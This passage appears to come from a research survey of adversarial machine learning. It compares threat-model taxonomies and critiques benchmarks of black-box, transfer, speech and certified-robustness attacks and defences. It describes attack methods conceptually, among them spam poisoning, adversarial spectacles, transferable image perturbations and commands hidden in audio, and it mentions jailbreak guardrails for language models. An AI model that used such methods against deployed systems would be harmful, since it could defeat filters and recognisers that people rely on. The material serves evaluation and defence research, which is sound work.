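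The proof of this companion theorem has a gap. It picks the function that does best on the attacked distribution, then assumes that the same function also beats the old class on ordinary data. The definition of a richer class guarantees a good function for each distribution separately, and these may be different functions. The step would be valid if the richer class contained something close to the true labelling rule, which is right on both distributions, but the paper doesn't state this assumption.

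The preprint's introduction announces a trade-off between resilience and precision. Richer classes need more data, and with a fixed dataset they may overfit, meaning that they learn accidents of the training set, so a practitioner has to balance the two. This argument is sensible, but neither theorem proves it, because both assume that data is plentiful.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

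Barreno, Nelson and colleagues had already asserted such a trade-off in *The security of machine learning* (2010). They wrote that making an algorithm more robust against worst-case attacks will generally make it less effective on average, but they gave no general proof.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues did prove a trade-off in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), for an artificial distribution. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability $p$ and which a small perturbation cannot flip. It also has a great many weak features, each shifted very slightly towards the label by an amount $\eta$. Averaging the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy. But an attacker who can move every feature by $2\eta$ reverses all of them at once. Tsipras and colleagues showed that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\delta$ then has an accuracy under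 attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both cases. More data or a richer model class does not help, because the bound holds for every classifier.

This is consistent with the preprint's remark about perfect classifiers, but it shows that the remark assumes an altered input still has a right answer. In the artificial distribution, an attacked input from one class has the weak features of the other class, so most of the evidence for the right answer is gone.

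Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020) that real images do not behave like this, at least at the perturbation sizes researchers usually test. They measured the distances between images in several standard collections and found that images from different classes lay more than twice the perturbation size apart. A classifier could therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust on this data. The training methods they tested still lost accuracy, which they blamed on the methods. Their result shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a realistic amount of data.

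A trade-off is therefore unavoidable for some distributions and perturbation sizes, but probably avoidable for the small perturbations in common image benchmarks. The preprint's theorem does not establish whether a trade-off is unavoidable in either case.

Its advice to use richer models also needs some care. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of ten years of research on these attacks, describes an earlier belief that nonlinear classifiers resist evasion better than linear ones. In 2013 two researchers reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. But that attack had in effect been designed for linear classifiers. Biggio and others designed one for nonlinear classifiers that followed the gradient of the classifier's output, and it worked. The companion theorem excludes this case, in which the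 attacker adapts to the richer class.

### What the threat model took from Barreno and colleagues

Papernot and colleagues said openly that they were building on earlier schemes. The most important is the one that Nelson and colleagues had used for their spam attacks, which Barreno and colleagues first published in 2006 and extended in 2010. Its three distinctions have names:

- Influence: causative attacks alter the training data, and exploratory attacks do not.
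- Security violation: integrity attacks let harmful inputs through (false negatives), and availability attacks usually block harmless ones (false positives).
- Specificity: targeted attacks concern one particular input, and indiscriminate attacks a broad class.

These three axes, with two options each, give eight classes of attack. In one causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless mail with the same words in another order. A filter that only counts words learns to treat those words as legitimate. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one particular message to deliver, and indiscriminate if any of many variants would do.

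The 2018 threat model keeps the division between training and inference, the word "exploratory", and the goals of integrity and availability from earlier work. Barreno and colleagues had also discussed the stationarity assumption, that training and inference data come from the same distribution, and described violations of it as the crux of secure learning. They offered their taxonomy as "a common language" eight years before Papernot and colleagues complained that the field had none. Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy to the scheme in 2011 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

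Papernot and colleagues mainly added the pipeline, the trust model, finer gradations of attacker capability and a place for model theft. They also changed some definitions, most clearly that of availability. Barreno and colleagues usually treated false positives as failures of availability. Huang and colleagues required enough false positives and false negatives to make the system unusable. Papernot and colleagues used the term to cover slow, inconsistent or missing output. All three definitions come from the same line of work, but a spam filter that blocks slightly too many legitimate emails would count as a failure under the first and not the second.

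The 2018 threat model also leaves out cost, a useful part of earlier work. Barreno and colleagues had modelled an attack as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm, the attacker chooses how to manipulate the data, and each mistake has a cost. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a report on a talk he gave that October, observed that early work on evasion had considered the attacker's costs and most recent work had not. He thought this was probably because of the popularity of image classifiers, whose inputs anyone can change almost instantly. He also called the layout based on training, testing and the security triad "classic", and organised his own talk around older principles for designing secure computer systems.

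### Perfect, limited and zero knowledge

Biggio and Roli also build on Barreno's taxonomy, but they define the attacker's knowledge more precisely. The attacker might know the training data $\mathcal{D}$, the features $\mathcal{X}$ the model uses, the learning algorithm $f$ and the trained parameters $w$. A hat over a symbol marks something the attacker has to estimate or replace.

- Perfect knowledge, or white-box: $(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{X},f,w)$. The attacker knows everything, which gives a worst-case test.
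- Limited knowledge, or gray-box: $(\hat{\mathcal{D}},\mathcal{X},f,\hat w)$. The attacker knows the features and the algorithm, gathers similar data and trains a surrogate. In a harder version, the attacker has to guess the algorithm too.
- Zero knowledge, or black-box: $(\hat{\mathcal{D}},\hat{\mathcal{X}},\hat f,\hat w)$. The attacker has to estimate all four.

Biggio and Roli point out that the "zero" in "zero-knowledge attack" is an exaggeration. For example, an attacker trying to fool a classifier of animal photographs knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

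Papernot and colleagues use the same words more loosely. Their white-box attacker has "some information about the model or its original training data", so someone who knows only the architecture counts as white-box, while Biggio and Roli would call that person gray-box. Their paper also applies the definition inconsistently. Access to the training data should make an attack white-box, but the table of inference attacks has a black-box row for attackers who have training data. Biggio and Roli's notation avoids the problem by recording each component separately, as in $(\hat{\mathcal{D}},\mathcal{X},f,\hat w)$, so readers do not need to know what the writer means by "white-box".

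Biggio and Roli's survey is better on two other points. They distinguish whose input the attacker wants misclassified from which wrong answer the attacker wants. They also object to defining adversarial examples by the smallest change that causes a misclassification, as Papernot and colleagues do, following Szegedy. A real attacker who can change an input by up to a certain amount would use all of it to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting a model's accuracy against the maximum size of the change.

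However, their scheme is less useful on privacy, which they mention but don't treat in detail, and it has no equivalent of the pipeline or the trust model. Their summary table has two blanks. One is for attacks on availability that change only test inputs. Barreno and colleagues had already found few of these, and suspected that anyone who wants to shut a system down has easier ways to do it. The other is for privacy attacks through the training data, which Papernot and colleagues also left out because they considered privacy during training a matter of ordinary access control.

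### Adversarial spectacles in all three schemes

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, printed coloured patterns on spectacle frames to fool face recognition. The wearer could dodge recognition or impersonate someone else. According to Motherboard, the system identified one of the researchers, a white man, as the actress Milla Jovovich. The main experiments were white-box, but Sharif and colleagues also demonstrated black-box variants, which the table in the 2018 SoK paper omits.

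The three schemes classify the white-box attack as follows.

| | Barreno and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | Biggio and Roli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | exploratory | inference | exploratory (evasion) |
| Harm | integrity or availability, depending on the use | integrity | integrity |
| Dodging | targeted | any wrong output ("untargeted") | targeted, error-generic |
| Impersonation | targeted | a chosen wrong output ("targeted") | targeted, error-specific |
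| Knowledge | no axis | white-box | perfect |
| Physical frames | no category | through the pipeline only | a constraint on changes |

Barreno and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues, and Biggio and Roli agree that dodging does not interfere with training. Their most confusing disagreement is over the word "targeted". Barreno and colleagues call dodging targeted because the attacker cares about one face, but in the usage that Papernot and colleagues record, it is untargeted because any wrong name will do. Biggio and Roli noticed this clash in the literature and gave the two meanings separate names, so only their scheme can describe dodging unambiguously.

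The two schemes also disagree about which attacks breach integrity. Barreno and colleagues considered only systems that sort inputs into harmful and harmless, and left systems with more classes to future work. To apply their scheme to face recognition, one has to decide what the system is for. At a door that opens for staff, an intruder who impersonates an employee is a harmful input that the system accepts, which is a false negative and a breach of integrity. At an airport with a watch list, somebody who dresses up as a wanted person sets off a false alarm, which is a false positive and so an attack on availability. Papernot and colleagues would call both cases attacks on integrity, because the attacker chose the output.

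Even "false positive" means different things in different papers. The 2018 paper cites the spectacles as an example of how false positives can damage the integrity of a login system. It uses the term for false matches, as is usual in face recognition. Barreno and colleagues count an input as positive when the system flags it as malicious, so they would call the same event a false negative. A reader who applied one paper's definition to the other would classify the attack under the wrong goal.

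Only Papernot and colleagues give the physical form of the attack its own row. Biggio and Roli could describe the frames as a constraint that fixes every pixel outside them, but that leaves out printing, lighting and the angle of the wearer's head. The row is still broad and covers both a cooperative volunteer in a laboratory and a stranger walking past a street camera. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises against live face recognition and compared their results with earlier computing research. They concluded that digital perturbations work well as attacks but do not capture the complexity of live systems.

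## Re-testing adversarial example attacks under matched assumptions

The 2018 threat model's table of inference attacks had four rows for black-box attackers, who differed in how much of the model's output they saw and whether they had its training data. Researchers often compare new attacks with older "black-box" attacks that belong in a different row. If the newer attacker knew more or used more computing time, a higher success rate is poor evidence that the method is better. Several later SoK papers identify what published attacks assume, and some also report re-running attacks with the assumptions matched.

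### Four questions about a black-box attacker

Attack researchers had already noticed that "black-box" covers very different situations. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) distinguished attackers who can send only a limited number of queries, those who see only part of the output, and those who see only the predicted label. They built attacks for these settings and fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service.

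Suya and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, organised the wider literature on image classifiers along four axes:

- Query access: can the attacker send inputs to the target model and adjust the attack to its answers?
- Feedback: does each answer contain a score for every label, scores for only the $k$ likeliest labels, or just the winning label?
- Quality of auxiliary data: how closely do the attacker's own data resemble the data behind the target?
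- Quantity of auxiliary data: how much of it does the attacker have?

Attackers with access to different information may both call their attacks black-box. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a website's filter can upload test pictures, but may learn only whether the site accepts each one, and has to gather training pictures elsewhere. A researcher who attacks a public model trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, can download the same training set.

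The axes also affect one another. An attacker with plenty of suitable data can train a substitute model and needs fewer queries, or none. An attacker with many queries can use them to copy the target (model extraction) or reconstruct information about its training data (model inversion). Suya and colleagues suggested that advances in extraction and inversion could therefore produce stronger black-box attacks.

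### Attackers who did worse with more information

Researchers have published many attacks for attackers who see every score, and many for attackers who see only the label. They have studied the setting in between much less, where a service returns, for example, the five most likely labels with their scores. Suya and colleagues adapted techniques from the full-score setting to this top-$k$ setting and beat the earlier attacks there. Their attack still did worse than existing label-only attacks, even though a label-only attacker receives less information.

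This cannot be a property of the setting itself. Let $V(I)$ be the best success rate that any attack could reach with feedback $I$ and a fixed number of queries. Then

$$V(\text{label})\le V(\text{top-}k)\le V(\text{all scores})$$

because an attacker who sees extra scores can ignore them and run the label-only attack. So the result means that nobody had yet found a good way to use the top-$k$ scores. One likely difficulty is that an attacker who wants a dog classified as a toaster gets no score for "toaster" until it reaches the top five, and before that has no sign of whether a change helped.

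The usual comparison hides this problem. A researcher who tests a new top-$k$ attack only against older top-$k$ attacks will report a clear advance, and a company that returns top-$k$ scores may conclude from the published success rates that its service is safer than it is. Researchers can expose the mistake by comparing attacks across neighbouring settings, but they need a taxonomy to identify those settings.

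### An old attack with equal knowledge

In a second experiment, Suya and colleagues re-tested an attack that another paper had used as a baseline and claimed to improve on. The baseline attacker could query the target but, unlike the attacker in the newer method, had no substitute models. When Suya and colleagues gave the baseline substitute models too, the claimed improvement no longer held.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an old attack needs 1,000 queries per image on average, and a new attack that starts from a substitute model needs 500. The new method looks twice as efficient. But suppose also that adversarial examples from the substitute fool the target straight away for 60% of images. If the old attacker tries those first and the remaining images are no harder than average, the old method needs

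$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 1{,}001\approx 401$$

queries. It now beats the new one, so the apparent advance came entirely from the substitute. The authors of a new attack may well report every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, if they run the old attack exactly as its inventors published it.

### Equal running time

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and sends it to the target. The attacker does nearly all the work on their own computer, and papers often measure the time this takes as a number of iterations. Suya and colleagues instead gave the attacks equal running time and found that some could reach notably higher success rates. A ranking after a short, fixed number of iterations partly reflects how quickly each attack improves, which matters little to an attacker who can leave a computer running overnight.

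Longer runs also produce more candidates, and an attacker who can't query the target has to pick one without feedback. Suya and colleagues called for better ways to choose.

Attack methods also differ in how much computation they do per iteration. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark paper, examined three methods that compute many gradients in each iteration. One of them, variance tuning, adds random noise to the image and computes 20 gradients per iteration. Li and colleagues gave a simple baseline the same kind of noise and the same number of gradients, and did the equivalent for the other two methods. The baselines performed better in all three comparisons. The benefit apparently came from averaging over altered copies of the image, not from the ideas that the methods' inventors had credited.

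They also showed that rankings depend on the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into changes to the image. The table gives the average accuracy of the models under attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. ILA++, FIA and NAA all work by disturbing a middle layer of the substitute network.

| Method added to the optimiser | Basic optimiser | Stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91.58% | 42.42% |
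| ILA++ (2020) | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| FIA (2021) | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| NAA (2022) | 72.65% | 42.60% |

Each newer method improves the attack a lot with the basic optimiser, and NAA is easily the best, but with the stronger optimiser NAA makes no useful difference and FIA weakens the attack. An attacker would gain far more from changing the optimiser than from adding any of these methods. Li and colleagues did not tune every combination of optimiser settings because there were too many, so accuracy under a good plain attack may be even lower than 42.42%.

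Later benchmarks still differ in what they hold equal. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and gave the untargeted ones ten iterations each. Some failed to beat established baselines. Variance tuning had an average success rate of 52.7%, against 38.3% for the plain momentum attack it builds on. But each of its ten iterations included many more gradient computations, an advantage that Li and colleagues had removed. Their earlier result is therefore more reliable for judging which attack is strongest for a given amount of computing.

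### From images to speech

*SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, argues that automatic speech recognition (ASR) and speaker identification systems are too different from image systems to assume that findings about images hold for them. The paper was posted in 2020 and presented at the IEEE Symposium in 2021.

An image classifier usually takes raw pixels and returns one label. A speech recogniser has more steps. Software filters out high frequencies, cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, and converts each frame into a few numbers that approximate what the human ear picks up. A neural network then gives a probability for each character in each frame. Finally, a decoder searches for the most likely words, so strings such as "llo-ockk" and "ll-ok-kk" can both become "lock".

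These steps make some attacks easier and others harder. Engineers designed the feature extraction by hand, and an attacker can exploit the ways it differs from human hearing. Attacks of this kind needed 15 queries or fewer and a few seconds of computing, and they worked on many recognisers because they depended little on the network. Gradient-based attacks, the standard approach for images, are harder to carry out on speech. Most speech networks at the time passed information forward from frame to frame, so the attacker had to optimise over the whole recording at once. The decoder's search also provides no gradient. An attacker who wants a voice assistant to open a door needs it to recognise an entire phrase, whereas an attacker altering a photograph needs only one wrong label.

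Abdullah and colleagues put 18 published attacks in one table and found that many papers lacked the information for a fair comparison. Only five attacks had a figure for how long the attacker needed, and only five had one for the number of queries. The team emailed the papers' authors about the gaps, and for ten attacks the authors replied that they had not tested whether their recordings would fool another system and did not expect them to.

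### Zero transfers in 257,211 recordings

Companies keep the internals of their voice assistants secret, so a white-box attack on an open recogniser threatens those products only if it transfers, meaning the same recording also works on them.

To test this, Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner to make one copy output a chosen phrase, such as "open the door". With 11 phrases, this gave 17,243 adversarial recordings. None of them made any other copy output the chosen phrase or even rank it among its ten most likely transcriptions.

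Next they trained nine more copies that also shared the same seed, and again nothing transferred. They attributed this to graphics processors, which introduce small random differences into training even when every setting is identical. A second attack, projected gradient descent, produced another 239,968 recordings, none of which transferred.

They also tried the easiest case, using the recogniser's second choice as the target. If the correct transcription was "Mary had a little lamb", the target might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Noisier recordings, for which the first copy assigned high confidence to the wrong transcription, transferred 40% of the time, and less noisy ones transferred 6.5% of the time. For the third choice, the rates were 31% and 3.0%.

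The zeros are slightly weaker evidence than the totals suggest, because many recordings were successive versions of the same attempt. The first experiment had at most 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase. But even 1,078 failures out of 1,078 would be strong evidence that these two attacks can't transfer a chosen phrase between copies of DeepSpeech. The broader conclusion, that the difficulty comes from "some inherent property of ASRs", needed more support, because Abdullah and colleagues had tested only one design and two similar attacks. They considered it impractical to test them all. They also ran no transfer test on speaker identification, although the paper's title includes it. *AS2T* (2022) later measured transfer among 14 speaker recognition systems and found that it varied widely. An attack could cut one system's accuracy by more than half and leave another's almost unchanged.

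### Why later tests of speech attacks disagreed

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, which they were writing at the same time. They suspected that the recordings had failed to transfer because they fitted one copy of DeepSpeech too closely. They started from the same Carlini and Wagner attack but added a noise model that forces the altered sound to survive disturbances. Five of their ten phrases then transferred from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's commercial recogniser. For "where is my car", 120 of 141 recordings worked on Microsoft's system, and for "open the front door", 13 of 59 did. "Turn off the light" worked there in 87 of 92 cases, but never on the next two versions of DeepSpeech.

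Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in Microsoft's five likeliest transcriptions, or DeepSpeech's ten. A voice assistant would normally act on the first. This explains only part of the disagreement, since Abdullah and colleagues had also checked the top ten and found nothing. Their recordings also contained a lot of noise. Engineers measure this as a signal-to-noise ratio:

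$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}$$

where $x$ is the original recording and $\delta$ the change. The ratios for the phrases that transferred lay between about 4 and 12 decibels. At 5 decibels, the original has only about three times the energy of the change, and a listener would probably notice that something was wrong with the song in which the command was hidden. So Chen and colleagues disproved the claim that transfer is impossible, but did not show that an attacker can do it quietly.

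Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, came closer to showing that. Abdullah had led the original study. They used a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, at which the original audio has 1,000 times the energy of the change, and attacked newer recognisers pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. They built 85 adversarial recordings against two such models at once and used a third to decide which version to keep, which is one way to choose a candidate without feedback. Six other models with similar pretraining transcribed between 50% and 81% of the attacker's text correctly, compared with less than 8% for four models without it.

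That percentage is one minus the word error rate, so getting half the words of a command right may be enough to score 50%, whereas Abdullah and colleagues required the whole phrase. This difference in scoring is far too small to explain the gap between the two groups of models. Olivier and colleagues also trained networks of one design without the pretraining, and attacks between these and the pretrained versions mostly failed. The 2020 result therefore seems to have held for the speech recognisers of its day but not for speech recognition in general.

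Abdullah and colleagues noted one exception, a gradient-based attack that had transferred to a commercial product. They guessed that the product was a fine-tuned version of the open model under attack, meaning that the company had trained the public model further on its own data. Fine-tuning a public model has since become a common way to build a speech recogniser. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) attacked four public models and sent the recordings to fine-tuned versions in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, without querying those versions while preparing the attack. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. This shows that keeping a fine-tuned model secret gives little protection when the attacker can download the original. It does not show that an attacker could make such a system obey a command, because the attack only had to cause a wrong transcription,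 which is much easier than producing a chosen phrase.

### Attacker knowledge as a partial order

The speech experiment also exposed a weakness in the paper's taxonomy. Abdullah and colleagues divided a recogniser into five parts: the task, preprocessing, feature extraction, inference and decoding. A white-box attacker knows all five, a grey-box attacker some, and a black-box attacker only the task. They added a "no-box" attacker who knows none, such as a caller trying to defeat a telephone surveillance system they have never seen. Under their rules, an attacker who knows anything within a part knows everything in it. However, the attacker in their transfer experiment knew the target's design, training data and settings but not its weights. Design and weights both belong to "inference", so this attacker does not fit the taxonomy.

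In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) proposed a more formal treatment of attacker knowledge based on order theory, the mathematics of rankings. One can write $A\preceq B$ when attacker $B$ can learn everything that attacker $A$ can. An attacker who sees the top five scores then ranks above one who sees only the label, and an attacker with complete access ranks above both.

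Some pairs of attackers can't be ranked by strength. If one has the training data but can't query the model, and another can query the model but has no data, each can learn something the other can't, so neither can be called stronger. Both can be called "black-box", which obscures this. Papers also use the term differently. Suya and colleagues count transfer attacks as black-box, while Fenaux and Kerschbaum, in later work with Christopher Srinivasa, reserve the term for attackers who query the model and treat transfer as a separate class.

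The 2024 paper combines the ordering with a game like those cryptographers use to define security. Such a game specifies what the defender does, what the attacker receives and what counts as winning. Results from the same game are comparable, and when results come from different games, a reader can see which rule changed. This partly fulfils Evans's suggestion, made after the Berkeley workshop in 2008, of a canonical attacker, but it provides a standard way to describe many attackers instead of one attacker for everybody.

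Ordering attackers by what they know doesn't measure how much the extra knowledge helps them. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared attacks from the literature and concluded that information about the target model is powerful, as most people had believed, and that transfer attacks might be less difficult than researchers had thought. Measuring how much one particular fact helps an attacker takes an experiment. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) tested how much it helps to know whether the target has a defence against adversarial examples, a fact missing from Suya and colleagues' four axes. They ran nine transfer attacks, with both defended and undefended substitutes, in an evaluation covering 181 image classifiers.

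Attackers did best when their substitute matched the target. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended substitute reduced accuracy by 4.61 percentage points more than undefended ones on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, and by 1.71 points more on ImageNet. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended substitutes, which understated the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. Against undefended targets, defended substitutes reduced accuracy by much less than undefended ones, with a difference of 49.20 points on CIFAR-10 and 25.05 on ImageNet. An attacker who has to guess would therefore lose more, on average, by wrongly assuming a defence than by wrongly assuming none. Fenaux and colleagues concluded that a company can gain security by not revealing whether it defends its model. They could not try every defended model as a substitute, so they picked three for each dataset,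 and they tested only attacks that aim for any wrong label.

### Image classifiers and small changes

A good objection to most of these experiments is that they impose a limit real attackers need not follow. Suya and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Fenaux and colleagues all studied image classifiers, where tests usually set a mathematical limit on the size of the change, such as forbidding any pixel to change by more than 8/255 of its range. Spammers and the makers of the adversarial spectacles did not follow such a limit. An attack that ranks first under the pixel limit may be useless against a street camera or a spam filter.

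Evidence from speech recognition partly supports this objection, because adversarial examples routinely transfer between image models but failed completely to transfer on DeepSpeech. The rankings of particular attacks are therefore the findings in these papers least likely to hold elsewhere. Their criticisms of method are more likely to hold, since a comparison that gives one attack an undue advantage is unfair whatever the model takes as input. Suya and colleagues themselves asked for tests in more diverse and harder settings.

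The size limit is practical because anyone can compute whether a change meets it. Without it, people have to judge whether a change is acceptable. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a way to collect such judgements for image attacks that have no size limit. One of these attacks, built against a different network, cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 98.9% to 26.6%. But when people judged images from a method that had won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks, a statistical test could not establish that the images looked as real as ordinary photographs. An experimenter who dropped the size limit and skipped the human judges would have overstated that method's success.

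Attack success is harder to define for newer models that describe images in sentences, because a description can be partly wrong, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) covers transfer attacks on leading models that accept images and text, and compares a new attack with an older one built on the same three substitute models. Both attacks succeeded less often as the success criterion became stricter, though the new one stayed ahead over most of the range of criteria. The paper also warns against applying a result from one version of a commercial model to other versions in the same family, which limits how long such a ranking remains useful.

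## How SoK papers compared defences

Researchers can rank attacks by how often they succeed if the attackers have the same knowledge and computing time. Defences are harder to rank because they should hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet, they usually reduce accuracy or add computing time, and they may make the system easier to attack in some other way.

Three SoK papers at the IEEE Symposium each concentrated on one of these problems. *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Linyi Li, Tao Xie and Bo Li, 2023) compared defences that come with a proof of robustness. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2024) studied the side effects of defences. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Xunguang Wang, Ji and colleagues, accepted for 2026) weighed the security that guardrails provide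 against their drawbacks. Such papers are in the minority. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) found that most SoK papers on AI security cite more attacks than defences.

### Proofs instead of attacks

Testing a classifier with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness. If an attack fools it on 60% of test images, it is robust on at most 40%, and a later attack may lower that figure. Li, Xie and Li organised the methods that give a lower limit by proving, for a particular image, that no change within a stated size can alter the classifier's answer.

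Suppose an attacker may replace the image $x_0$ with any $x$ within distance $\epsilon$. Let $f(x)_y$ be the network's score for label $y$, and $y_0$ the right label. For each wrong label $y'$, the question is how small the lead of the right label can get:

$$\mathcal{M}(y_0,y')=\min_{\lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\epsilon}\big(f(x)_{y_0}-f(x)_{y'}\big)$$

If this is positive for every wrong label, the image is certified. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a method certifies, and no attack within the size limit can push the network's accuracy below it.

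The taxonomy sorts methods first by how they handle the minimum:

- Complete verification finds out whether the minimum is positive. If it fails to certify an image, an adversarial example exists.
- Incomplete verification computes a number that is certainly no larger than the minimum. It is faster, but a failure may only mean that the bound was loose.
- Probabilistic verification is a kind of incomplete verification for classifiers that vote over noisy copies of the image. It has a small chance of certifying an image wrongly, usually set at 0.1%.

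Complete verification is slow because it may have to check a huge number of combinations of active and inactive neurons. Most of the networks in question use ReLU neurons, which are active when their input is positive, passing it on unchanged, and otherwise output zero. If we knew which neurons were active, the network would reduce to a linear formula and the minimum would be easy to find. But 30 undecided neurons allow over a billion combinations. Branch-and-bound methods split the problem one neuron at a time and drop a whole group of cases when a rough bound settles them all.

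Incomplete methods are fast because they discard information. Suppose two neurons both output $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic, the fastest of these methods, keeps only the range of each neuron and not the fact that the two outputs are equal, so it puts the result anywhere between −1 and 1. After a few layers, the ranges are often too wide to prove anything.

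Another approach limits how fast the scores can change. If the right label leads by $m$, and the lead can't shrink by more than $K$ per unit of distance, the image is safe within a radius of $m/K$. $K$ is a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid $K$. Ten layers that can each double a distance give $K=1{,}024$, so the certified radius for a lead of 3 is only 0.003. Some researchers therefore build networks from layers that never stretch distances.

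Better engineering can't remove all of these limits. Complete verification is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, its running time grows exponentially in the worst case, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true safe radius. Li, Xie and Li also warn that some complete verifiers ignore rounding errors, which an adversary can exploit to obtain a false certificate.

### Twenty methods under one time limit

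Li, Xie and Li put more than 20 verification and training methods into one toolbox. They tested the deterministic methods on seven network designs for CIFAR-10, with between 50 and about 200,000 neurons. They trained each design in two ways: on adversarial examples (adversarial training) and to be easy to verify (certified training). Each method had 60 seconds per image to prove that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel value could alter the label.

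The table gives results for the smallest and largest designs. CROWN is an incomplete method that tracks how each neuron depends on the input, so its bounds are usually tighter than those from plain intervals.

| | Smallest, adversarial training | Smallest, certified training | Largest, adversarial training | Largest, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by branch-and-bound | 19% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
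| Certified by CROWN | 15% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified by intervals | 0% | 27% | 0% | 28% |
| Accuracy under attack | 22% | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Accuracy without attack | 33% | 31% | 66% | 46% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the certification and attack rows. For the smallest network with adversarial training, it is between 19% and 22% on these images. For the largest, it is between 0% and 41%, so the benchmark can't show whether that network is robust. Certified training narrows the range to between 28% and 31%, but cuts ordinary accuracy from 66% to 46%.

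Interval bounds, the crudest method, did best on the largest network, partly because the certified training was designed for this kind of bound. Networks trained for one verification method often do badly under another. More surprisingly, training with tighter bounds does not always produce better certificates. Li, Xie and Li mention a conjecture that tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and so harder to optimise, but say there is still no theoretical explanation.

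The time limit and the small number of test images both affect the ranking. Li, Xie and Li counted any method that took more than 60 seconds as a failure, which lowers the scores of complete verification most. They chose this limit to save time and energy, and published the toolbox so that others could try longer ones. They used only 100 images, so each image changes a method's score by one percentage point. They tested every method on the same images, which makes large differences trustworthy, but a gap of one or two points means little.

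### Randomized smoothing

None of these deterministic methods could certify anything useful on ImageNet, whose images are much larger. Only methods based on randomized smoothing could. They add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, run an ordinary classifier on each copy, and take the most common label. The classifier can have any design because the proof uses only the labels it outputs.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Li, Xie and Li credit the standard certificate to Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who proved in 2019 that the vote can't change within a radius of

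$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so

$$R\approx 0.25\times 2.56\approx 0.64$$

The formula follows from how much the noise distributions around the original and attacked images overlap. If the attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the noisy copies move with it, but most of them land where copies of the original could also have landed. In the worst case, the probability of the winning label falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$, and that of the runner-up rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. The winning label stays the same as long as the first probability is larger. In the example, both reach 0.5 at $r\approx0.64$.

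This radius is a Euclidean distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Dividing it by the square root of the number of values gives the guarantee against an attacker who may change every value a little. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.64 becomes about 3/255 per value. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the guarantee shrinks to about 0.4/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Theorists have shown that any certificate based only on the label probabilities has this problem as images get larger.

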